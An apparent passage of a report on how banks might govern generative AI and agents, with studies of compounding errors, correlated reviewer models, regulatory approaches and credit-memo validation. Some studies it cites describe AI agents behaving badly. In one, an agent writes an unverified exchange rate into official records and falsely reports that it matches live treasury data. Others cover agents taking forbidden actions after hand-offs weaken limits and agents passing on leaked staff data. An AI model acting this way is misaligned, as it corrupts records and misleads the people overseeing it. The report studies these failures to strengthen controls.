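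A customer would have struggled to find the routing bug by checking samples. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 100 answers had about a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests, and some misrouted requests probably still got good answers. The misrouting rate also differed between cloud services offering nominally the same model. The bug misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

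Answers got worse again in spring 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that the model did by default, to cut delays. It later decided that this had been the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
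- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter messages. Weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader evaluation found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Users again noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. The models kept their names in both years, so a bank that recorded only the model's name would have had no sign of a change.

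A vendor may use a different model for part of a task. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one exam and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log, so anyone who kept only the answers could not have known which model wrote them.

### How errors add up in a chain

Suppose the example bank uses AI agents, generative AI systems that act through software with limited human direction, to process applications from self-employed people. One agent copies the applicant's income from tax returns, and another works out what the applicant can afford. Other agents write a summary, draft a decision and update the customer's file. If each of these five steps is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are correct in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). Of 10,000 applications,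 about 961 would have an error in at least one step.

The bank then adds an AI reviewer that it expects to catch 80% of the 960 wrong results, leaving 192. But suppose the reviewer always makes half of the same errors itself, for example because it misreads the same tax form in the same way. It then misses all 480 of those errors and catches 80% of the other 480, so 576 wrong results remain, three times as many as the bank expected.

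| Assumption | Wrong results per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| **Five steps, no review** | 961 |
| **Reviewer catches 80% of all errors** | 192 |
| **Reviewer shares half of the errors and catches 80% of the others** | 576 |
| **No review, but each later step corrects half of the wrong results it receives** | 375 |
| **No review, and all five steps fail on the same applications** | 200 |

The first three rows assume that an error at any step makes the final result wrong because no later step corrects it. That is often too pessimistic. An agent that calculates what an applicant can afford might detect that an income of $900,000 doesn't fit a rent of $700 and go back to the tax return. If every later step corrected half of the wrong results it received, 375 would be wrong at the end even without a reviewer. The calculation with the reviewer also assumes that the reviewer never makes a correct result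 wrong.

When several steps fail on the same cases, fewer results are wrong overall, but a reviewer that shares those failures is less useful. If all five steps fail on the same 2% of applications, perhaps because those tax returns are badly scanned, only 200 of the 10,000 results are wrong. A reviewer that also fails on those applications catches none of the errors.

### What happens when AI works on AI's output

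Language models can damage a document through repeated editing, even when the instructions are clear. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and computer code. They asked each model for an edit and then for its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without marking each edit by hand. Each model made ten such pairs of edits in a row, with no human correction in between.

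| Match with the original document | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

More than 80% of these models' losses came from occasional failures, each a drop of at least ten percentage points in one pair of edits. Between 38% and 55% of their runs had at least one such failure, so a manager who checked a single finished document had roughly an even chance of picking one without a failure. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, which made their errors harder to notice, since a wrong figure is less obvious than a missing page.

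Basic tools for reading files and running code did not help. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3% with them and 71.5% without, though better tools might have helped. Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The main exception to the damage was Python code, which most models returned intact.

Compounding the early error rate would have overstated the final damage. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the document in the first pair of edits. Losing the same share ten times would have left about 56%, but it kept 71.5%. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o, which came out 16 months before GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7%, and models released since GPT-5.4 probably do better still.

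Ordinary office files have parts that a reader may never see. In *DocOps* (2026), AI agents often made edits that looked right but damaged formulas, lost hidden spreadsheet pages or left old pages in the wrong place. If the bank's agent replaces a formula with its current value, the spreadsheet stays correct only until someone enters next month's data.

Errors also arise when a strong model delegates reading to a weaker one. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an AI agent had to choose between two possible answers using a store of documents, which it either read itself or had another agent report on. When the reader was a weaker model, errors occurred in 20 of 180 trials in Claude Code and 44 of 180 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When both agents used the same type of model, there were no errors in Claude Code and one in Codex. The main agent asked the reader only for a summary,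 which may have let the weaker models leave out the detail that mattered, but the experiment did not establish this. A company that uses a cheap model for reading and an expensive one for decisions may therefore lose some of the expensive model's accuracy.

Hand-offs can weaken instructions as well as facts. The example bank's rule that nobody may use a certain model for loans above $25,000 might reach the next agent as a note that the model "works best" below that amount. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured how often a binding limit lost its force in this way. With DeepSeek's V4 Pro without extended reasoning, the limit lost its force in 70% of trials, and the system went on to take the forbidden action in 43%. For GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, the figures were 3% and zero. The choice of model clearly mattered, but these rates don't apply to every workflow, because the researchers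 tested several kinds of hand-off and some were worse than others.

A wrong figure becomes harder to recognise as AI agents use it in calculations and explanations. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, made calculations, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong figures after the extraction step. In their example, Boeing's cost of sales changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The next agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writing agent attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The reviewing agent, which has no access to the filing, approves the well-argued paragraph.

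GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the correct figures, flagged 72% of the planted errors in the original list but only 51% in the finished report. GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer Qwen3.5 caught 87% in the list. Even a much better auditor would have trouble spotting a wrong but plausible figure without seeing the filing. Checking against the source after every hand-off left 16% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58% for one check at the end. Part of that gap came from the experiment's design, which let the final check flag errors but not correct them.

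An AI agent can make a mistake several steps before anything looks wrong. In the 95 failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the first visible symptom appeared a median of five steps after the error. In about 90% of one system's failed runs, there was evidence against the mistake, but the agents did not use it. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to recover.

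Later steps sometimes stop an error. *EAIR* (2026) tested workflows like those of a large company, including one in which requests were supposed to go to a reviewer who had the relevant policy. The request didn't reach that reviewer in 149 of 240 trials, but only six trials went wrong at every stage through to final approval. In the same study, later steps were much less likely to stop leaks of confidential staff information. When one agent disclosed something it should have kept private, the next agent passed it on in 70 of 73 cases. A bank can't assume that a later step will correct an error unless that step has the information and instructions to do so.

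### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A reviewing model from a different company can still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

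Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grading model tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A company that uses an AI reviewer to measure its error rate may therefore underestimate that rate.

Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, could pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, when one model was wrong, the other model in a pair was also wrong about 60% of the time, slightly more than the half assumed in the example bank's calculation.

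A vote among the three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will all disagree with a wrong key. Checking a loan file is also a different task from choosing between two responses, and a reviewer with access to the original documents might do better at it.

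The frontier models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of smaller, openly available models (0.07, compared with 0.56 among the three frontier models). But the small models were right just 66% of the time on average, so a bank that chose one as its reviewer would get a more independent but less accurate check.

Adding more models doesn't remove the errors that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote or choice among their answers could have solved those problems. Chen also predicted this share from how often each pair of models failed together, and got 2.3%. The prediction used a Gaussian copula, the kind of formula that underestimated joint mortgage defaults before 2008. With so few shared failures, the true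 share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

People may be more independent reviewers than other AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This independence shrinks if the reviewer reads the AI's answer first and accepts it.

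### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether a computer system was working as intended. The system helps enforce the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in it, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

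The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them on five different pages. An article by another academic also appeared not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article. Its summary of a Federal Court case contained errors, including an invented quotation from the judgment (Fortune, 2025).

The department had allowed Deloitte to use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case. It acknowledged that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes without saying that AI was the likely cause. Deloitte had also not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

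Deloitte corrected the report in September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of the contract's value of about A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

The false citations made readers doubt a Deloitte report whose main purpose was to give the government independent assurance, though many firms would have rated formatting citations as low-risk because it looks like clerical work. The citations were unusually easy to prove wrong, since anyone could look for the books. Even so, the department didn't hear about them until seven weeks after the date of the report, and the person who pointed them out, Chris Rudge of Sydney University, was an expert in welfare law. An error in a private interview note or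 an internal calculation would have been harder for anyone outside Deloitte to check.

### When AI text becomes a company record

An AI system's mistake can persist after the conversation ends if someone saves the result. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an employee pastes in a claim that the approved exchange rate has fallen from 0.92 to 0.88 euros per dollar. According to the company's records, the approved rate is 0.92 and only the treasury department's own data feed can show a later change. Without verifying the new rate, GPT-5.6 Sol had another agent write 0.88 into the company's official list of rates. It then checked that the edit had gone through and told the employee that the list now matched the live treasury data.

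Anyone who uses the list afterwards sees what looks like an official rate. At 0.88, a bill for $100,000 converts to €88,000 instead of €92,000. If an AI agent later compares an invoice with the list and both use the wrong rate, it will find that they agree. The match looks like independent confirmation, even though the rate in one document was copied from the other.

Records that were correct when written can cause the same problem once they are out of date. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), small language models received notes with outdated conclusions. When a current note was also present, the more capable models usually followed it. Without one, every model tested tended to follow the old conclusion, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The example bank could face this problem if a customer changed jobs after an AI agent had summarised their income, and the next agent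 found only the summary.

An error in stored text can also outlast the fault that caused it. Anthropic's routing repair on 4 September 2025 sent later requests to the right servers, but it did not correct any mistakes in contracts, reports or customer files written during August. Suppose a faulty model puts the wrong income in 20 of the example bank's customer files before the vendor fixes the model, and staff or AI agents use each file three times a year. They will use a wrong income 60 times in the following year, and each time they may copy it into another document.

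## Do regulators and banks treat generative AI as a model?

Canada's financial supervisor treats generative AI as a model, and Britain's supervisor applies its model principles to all types of AI. The American agencies exclude generative AI from their model guidance but still hold banks responsible for controlling it. Most banks have classified tools such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant as office software, while a few validate them.

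Classifying a tool as a model can determine whether it goes into the inventory, gets a risk tier and has to pass an independent test before anyone relies on it.

### The American exclusion

In a footnote to their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC called generative AI and AI agents "novel and rapidly evolving" and excluded them from its scope. In the same footnote, they left each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a credit model built with machine learning.

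The exclusion depends on the technology, not on how the bank uses it. Suppose the example bank replaced its credit model with a language model that read each application and gave a probability of default. The bank would make the same decisions from the same kind of number, but the new model would fall outside the guidance, even though it would probably be harder to check.

The boundary is also awkward when a bank uses both kinds of model in one decision. If a language model extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and the credit model uses that figure, validators have a reason to examine the extraction, because under the guidance they should assess the quality of a model's inputs. If the language model instead writes a summary for a loan officer, the guidance doesn't cover any part of the process.

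Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting to write detailed rules on AI agents, since rules written in 2026 could be out of date within a year, whereas the 2011 guidance lasted 15. But banks still have to face the risks in the meantime, as Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Those risks may soon grow. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring 2026 risk report found that banks were using generative AI mainly for productivity and customer service but might extend it to "material financial decisions". The same report listed a lack of explainability and difficulties with validation among the problems of these systems (Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*).

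When the agencies published the exclusion, the OCC announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". Agencies often use these public calls for comments before writing guidance. The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative AI and AI agents in particular. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, nearly eight months later.

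### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's guideline includes AI in its definition of a model. When the regulator, OSFI, consulted on the guideline, firms objected that this definition was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had kept it "intentionally broad". Firms also asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents and writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the strictest requirements. OSFI offered no blanket exemption, but it lets firms rate each model's risk according to how they use it.

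That is a sensible answer, because errors in the firms' two examples have different consequences. A poor marketing email may lose the bank a few customers. A summary that leaves out an applicant's missed rent payments can lead to a bad loan, and if the tool regularly makes this mistake, to hundreds of bad loans.

OSFI was stricter about vendors. Firms wanted a grace period to use a vendor's updated model before validating it. OSFI refused, though a firm may allow limited exceptions for specific uses. It also made no allowance for vendors that won't provide enough documentation. If a vendor's product contains another company's language model, the firm's review should cover that model too.

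These expectations will be difficult to meet. A bank can't validate an update it doesn't know about, such as the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. For vendors with secret methods or changing data, OSFI expects firms to have controls that assess whether the product is responding appropriately. A bank may have to rely on these controls to discover that the product has changed.

OSFI's final guideline is looser than the draft on risks further downstream of a model. The draft referred to these risks explicitly, and firms asked how far they had to follow them. OSFI then removed the reference and let each firm choose a reasonable distance based on the model's risk rating. A bank might therefore give its document summariser a low rating, not check where the summaries go, and miss that they feed a decision with a high rating.

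Britain has taken a middle course. Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers in April that the SS1/23 principles apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. They intended to build on the principles during 2026 with examples of good practice, and were keeping the need for further AI rules under review.

Firms have mostly supported this approach. The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, one each with the largest international banks, other British banks and insurers. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But firms have an interest in lighter rules, and insurers are not subject to SS1/23, so their support is weak evidence that the principles control the risk well.

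The firms' comments on their own methods are more informative because they were less flattering. Several thought they could not keep validating models in the traditional way as generative AI and agents spread. Validators usually try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants considered unworkable for the most complex systems. They suggested relying more on tests, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Some also doubted that a person could keep checking the work of AI agents. The British principles cover generative AI, but the banks are unsure how to apply them to it.

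An international bank may have to follow all three approaches. Its summarising tool could count as a model in Toronto but fall outside the model guidance in New York. Participants at the roundtables complained that such differences raise costs and stop firms from using the same AI tool across borders.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. The framework uses the government's term "super intelligence", which comes from an executive order that autumn and covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC noted that the framework is more relevant to generative AI and agents, because the April guidance already covers other AI.

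It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six headings. The table lists each component once, although human review also belongs under oversight and cybersecurity also belongs under resilience.

| Heading | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Which actions the AI may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| **Risk** | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
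| **Control** | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review and intervention; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| **Oversight** | Who monitors the AI and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting |
| **Resilience** | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience |
| **Assurance** | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

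Model risk management is only one of the sixteen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC wrote that some model risk management principles may be useful for generative AI, but that a bank may need to adapt how often, how thoroughly and how independently it tests a system. This is partly because answers vary from one attempt to the next and vendors update their models continuously.

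The framework suggests ranking uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much the bank lets the AI decide and do, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance would leave out both systems because the first is an agent and the second is generative.

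Other factors include whether the bank can reverse the action and how many other systems depend on it. At the example bank, an agent that sends money abroad would rank above one that proposes a repayment date, because the bank can correct a wrong date but may never recover money sent in error.

Under this ranking, a bank may give a tool a lower rating because a loan officer approves every output, but reviewers can miss many of the errors, as Biro and colleagues found with physicians. The framework partly allows for this, since it expects people who supervise an AI system without approving each action to have both the authority and the practical ability to step in. An officer with forty files to clear may not have time to step in, even with the authority to do so.

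The OCC also suggests that monitoring should cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Suppose the bank's agent makes 100,000 payments a month and ten of them are wrong. Its accuracy is 99.99%, which would meet almost any target, but one of the ten could be a payment of $2 million to the wrong company. If staff checked a random sample of 1,000 payments, there would be about a 90% chance that it included none of the ten errors.

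Errors that several systems share get less attention, even though a bank may use one language model for dozens of tasks. The April guidance recommends looking at aggregate risk. The framework says it implies no requirement to add up AI risk across the bank, though it mentions concentrations as a possible subject for internal reports.

The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. Most of its suggestions are about what a bank "may" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should consider how AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans and breaches of the law, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

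Banks may follow the framework even though it isn't binding. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks usually comply closely with such guidance. Knowing what examiners may ask also gives banks a reason to prepare answers. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly. It disclosed that it wrote the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

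### What examiners ask

American examiners were asking about AI well before the framework appeared. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks to learn how they used AI. Examiners asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its permitted limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards.

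By October, three American regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

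Nearly all of these reported questions concern security and control. They would help an examiner find a bank that could not stop a rogue agent, but not one whose AI summaries had been leaving out missed payments for six months. The reports rely on a few anonymous sources and probably don't include every question. Still, hidden error seems to have had less attention than cyberattacks, whose damage people notice much sooner.

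State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners reviewing AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A small state bank may therefore face a structured review of its AI even though the federal guidance on models is mainly for large banks.

Officials disagree about future policy. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). In September, a group of attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee warned that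 new limits on when examiners may criticise a bank could obstruct the oversight of AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

Not all banks had asked for an exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association wanted the guidance on models and suppliers to apply to both banks and their non-bank competitors as they adopted AI. It argued that this would build public trust. The change would also have imposed on those competitors some of the costs that banks already had.

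### Can a bank validate generative AI?

Most banks had avoided validating generative AI before the agencies excluded it. According to the Risk.net opinion article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, these banks classified Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools, which let them give the tools to staff quickly. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, however, validated generative AI by default, including assistants such as Copilot, while the 2011 guidance was still in force.

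The label "productivity tool" was defensible for many uses, because the 2011 guidance covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and drafting an email doesn't produce one. But banks also use generative AI to assess credit risk and predict which trades will fail to settle, according to another Risk.net article, *Model risk in the age of generative AI*. Banks have long validated the models they use for these tasks.

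The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which companies build applications. People who take this view point out that a model's theory is hard to review when nobody fully understands how the model works, and that its outputs are hard to compare with outcomes when its answers vary.

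Neither difficulty rules out validation. Banks already test vendors' models whose code they cannot see, and the April guidance accepts that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. The example bank could take 500 old loan files in which staff had confirmed the applicant's income, run them through the language model, and count the wrong income figures. If it found ten, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. Running each file several times would take longer but would also show how much the answers vary.

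The objection is much stronger when it concerns purpose. Validators check whether a model is fit for its use, and a general assistant has no single use. The test on 500 loan files wouldn't measure how well the same model summarises a legal contract. In that sense the head of AI is right that a bank can't validate the foundation model as a whole, but it can validate an application that does one defined job.

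Validation also takes time. Supporters of the quick rollout told Risk.net that it was a roadblock and that banks could not risk falling behind. If the example bank had 300 uses of generative AI and each took a validator three weeks, eight validators working on nothing else would need more than two years. By then the vendor would have replaced the model several times. This is a good argument against validating every use to the same standard, but it doesn't justify skipping the few uses that could do serious damage.

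Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argued in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026 that banks should classify both generative AI systems and the applications built on them as models, and validate them before use. He told Risk.net that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense and that the process will be less exhaustive than for a conventional model. He thinks validation is still worth doing because it brings a system's weaknesses, especially invented content, to the attention of the people whose job is to manage them.

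Sharma bases the recommendation on tests whose results he withheld as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how many errors validation found. Practice at Bank of America and Goldman Sachs shows that large banks can put generative AI through a validation process, but not that the process made their use of it safer. Sharma also wants staff to use a library of approved prompts and calls human review "the single most important control" against invented content. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that human review is reliable enough for that role.

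A better justification for his proposal is how people behave when a label determines which controls apply. Someone in a hurry to launch a tool gains by calling it a productivity tool, much as German banks gained from low estimates of risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, warned that subtle errors of classification are the most likely to persist and can compound over time. Its example was the AAA rating, which led investors and regulators to treat company bonds and repackaged mortgage tranches as equally safe. The label "productivity tool" can likewise cover both a birthday message to a colleague and a summary used to decide whether someone gets a loan.

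Leaving a tool out of the inventory also makes it harder to find later. The opinion piece in American Banker that defended the 2011 guidance asked whether banks have an auditable list of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and employees' personal accounts on work devices. A bank without such a list wouldn't know which decisions to recheck if a vendor admitted that its model had been giving bad answers for a month.

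Risk.net expects the agencies to issue separate guidance on generative AI eventually, because the 2011 guidance also turned existing industry practice into expectations. If they do, banks that give up validation now may have to rebuild it. New guidance could take a long time, however, since the agencies spent 2026 reducing what they expect of banks. The example bank has a more immediate reason to test its summarising tool, because it will bear the losses from bad loans whether or not an examiner asks about them.

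## How would bank controls have to change for generative AI?

A bank could keep most of its controls, but it would have to apply them to a whole chain of steps instead of a single model. It would need to repeat its tests whenever a vendor changes something and keep records that let it correct every document containing a mistake. A bank can check credit scores by comparing them with loan repayments, but it would learn very little about written text that way.

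### The credit memo

Suppose the example bank also lends to small businesses and produces 2,000 credit memos a month. A credit memo describes a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. One language model summarises the borrower's accounts, and a second drafts the memo from that summary. A loan officer approves the memo, and the bank stores it for later reviews of the loan.

A bakery applies for a loan. It had sales of $400,000 last year, the same as the year before, and also sold a delivery van for $60,000. The first model adds the two and reports revenue of $460,000. The second model writes in the loan memo that revenue grew by 15%, and the officer approves the loan. A year later, sales are again $400,000, but the reviewer compares them with the $460,000 in the stored memo and concludes that revenue has fallen by 13%.

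In a survey for McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk*, just over 40% of respondents had or planned generative AI projects in credit applications. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often AI-written financial documents contain mistakes. In that study, four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings, and an automated checker compared 77,272 claims in the memos with the filings. Depending on the system, the filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

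OpenAI's Codex made about 63 claims per memo, and the filings contradicted 1.77% of them. These errors clustered, so 37% of its memos contained at least one, compared with about 68% if the errors had been independent. The memos with errors had three on average. People reviewed 200 of the claims marked as contradicted and agreed with the checker on 188.

Many of these errors may have been trivial. In the example bank, 2% of memos contain a serious error, meaning one that could have changed the loan decision or terms. The table lists what would happen to each control.

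| Control | Result | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| **Model inventory** | Needs change | Covers the whole chain, including later uses of the memo |
| **Tiering** | Carries over | Adds speed of change and freedom to act |
| **Validation** | Needs change | Tests one defined task on the bank's own files |
| **Change control** | Needs change | Repeats a fixed test, even when the vendor announces nothing |
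| **Outcomes analysis** | Fails for the text | People compare memos with accounts instead |
| **Ongoing monitoring** | Needs change | Concentrates on risky memos |
| **Officer's approval** | Fails as the main safeguard | The bank measures how many errors officers catch |
| **Record-keeping** | Needs change | Traces each figure forwards and backwards |
| **Fallback** | Carries over | The bank keeps enough people who can write memos |
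| **Effective challenge** | Carries over | Validators can still block or restrict a use |

### Registering the chain and ranking its risk

An inventory that listed only the bank's two language models would not show that a mistake in a summary can end up in next year's loan review. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants banks to manage the risk of the whole workflow. The inventory it proposes would cover the system's boundaries, main components, vendors and affected business processes, according to *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of the institute's report by the consultancy Iason. It would also include the prompts, which are the bank's written instructions to the models. The institute recommends version control and review for prompts because changing one line can alter every memo.

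For the credit memo, the entry would name both models, their prompts, the source of the accounts, the officer's role and everyone who uses the stored memos. According to Morrison Foerster's explanation of the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank may also record who or what can start the system and which data it can reach.

A bank with hundreds of AI tools can't examine each one this closely. The Turing report describes banks that review similar low-risk tools as a group and validate shared components once. A tool that corrects grammar in emails could go into such a group, but the memo chain should have its own entry.

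As the OCC suggests, the bank should rate the chain by the consequences of an unnoticed error and how easily the bank could reverse them. The loan itself is the hard part to reverse here. The Turing report adds three factors to the usual ones: dependence on vendors, how fast the system changes, and how much it does on its own. It also recommends setting conditions that would trigger a new rating. For example, the bank might rate the chain again if it starts approving loans below $20,000 without an officer.

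The Turing report includes a case study of a system that drafts parts of credit applications from large corporate clients, with a person reviewing the text. Iason describes this use as low-impact. That rating is reasonable only if the reviewers catch most serious mistakes, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they may not. The example bank should rate the chain as if nobody reviewed the memos, then lower the rating only if tests show that its officers catch errors.

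### Validating the task

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a bank's own tests, because they don't include its documents, products or rules. Staff at the consultancy Prometeia argue this in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026). They also recommend testing each step in a system separately. At the example bank, validators could run 300 randomly chosen past applications through the chain and compare both the summary and the memo with the accounts. If a memo is wrong, they can then tell whether the first model misread the accounts or the second misused a correct summary.

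Luo and colleagues' four types of error give validators something specific to look for:

- **Time:** the memo presents an event from a later period as an established fact.
- **Unit:** a figure has the wrong size or sign.
- **Context:** the model takes a figure from the wrong place, such as the next row of a table.
- **Concept:** the model confuses two different measures, as it did with the bakery's revenue and the money from the van.

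A memo can also contain false claims that information is missing. Codex wrote that Home Depot had "not disclosed" its growth in comparable sales, although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Codex made 132 errors of this kind. An officer who reads only the memo would have no reason to look for the figure.

Suppose the validators find no serious errors in the 300 applications. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 memos would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free checks, so 100 checks would only rule out rates above about 3%.

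This calculation assumes that the validators notice every serious error. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in mostly Chinese-language financial documents. Human reviewers found 61% of the errors that needed only general knowledge and about 44% of those that needed financial knowledge or reasoning. If the example bank's validators notice half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 memos only puts the true rate below about 2%. Two people who check the same memo separately, each starting from the accounts, would probably miss fewer errors.

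Validators should also ask whether the bank needs a language model for every step. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees giving their own views, recommends comparing a generative model with a simpler method, such as one that extracts passages instead of rewriting them. Ordinary software could copy the revenue line from the bakery's accounts, and the language model could write only the text around it. But the software would need the accounts in a standard format, and small businesses often send scans.

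### Repeating a fixed test

Validation applies only to the version of the system that the validators tested. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new model, prompt or search tool as a controlled change, and retesting the system on cases it previously got right, known failures and high-risk cases. A bank can keep these cases, with their correct answers, as a fixed test set.

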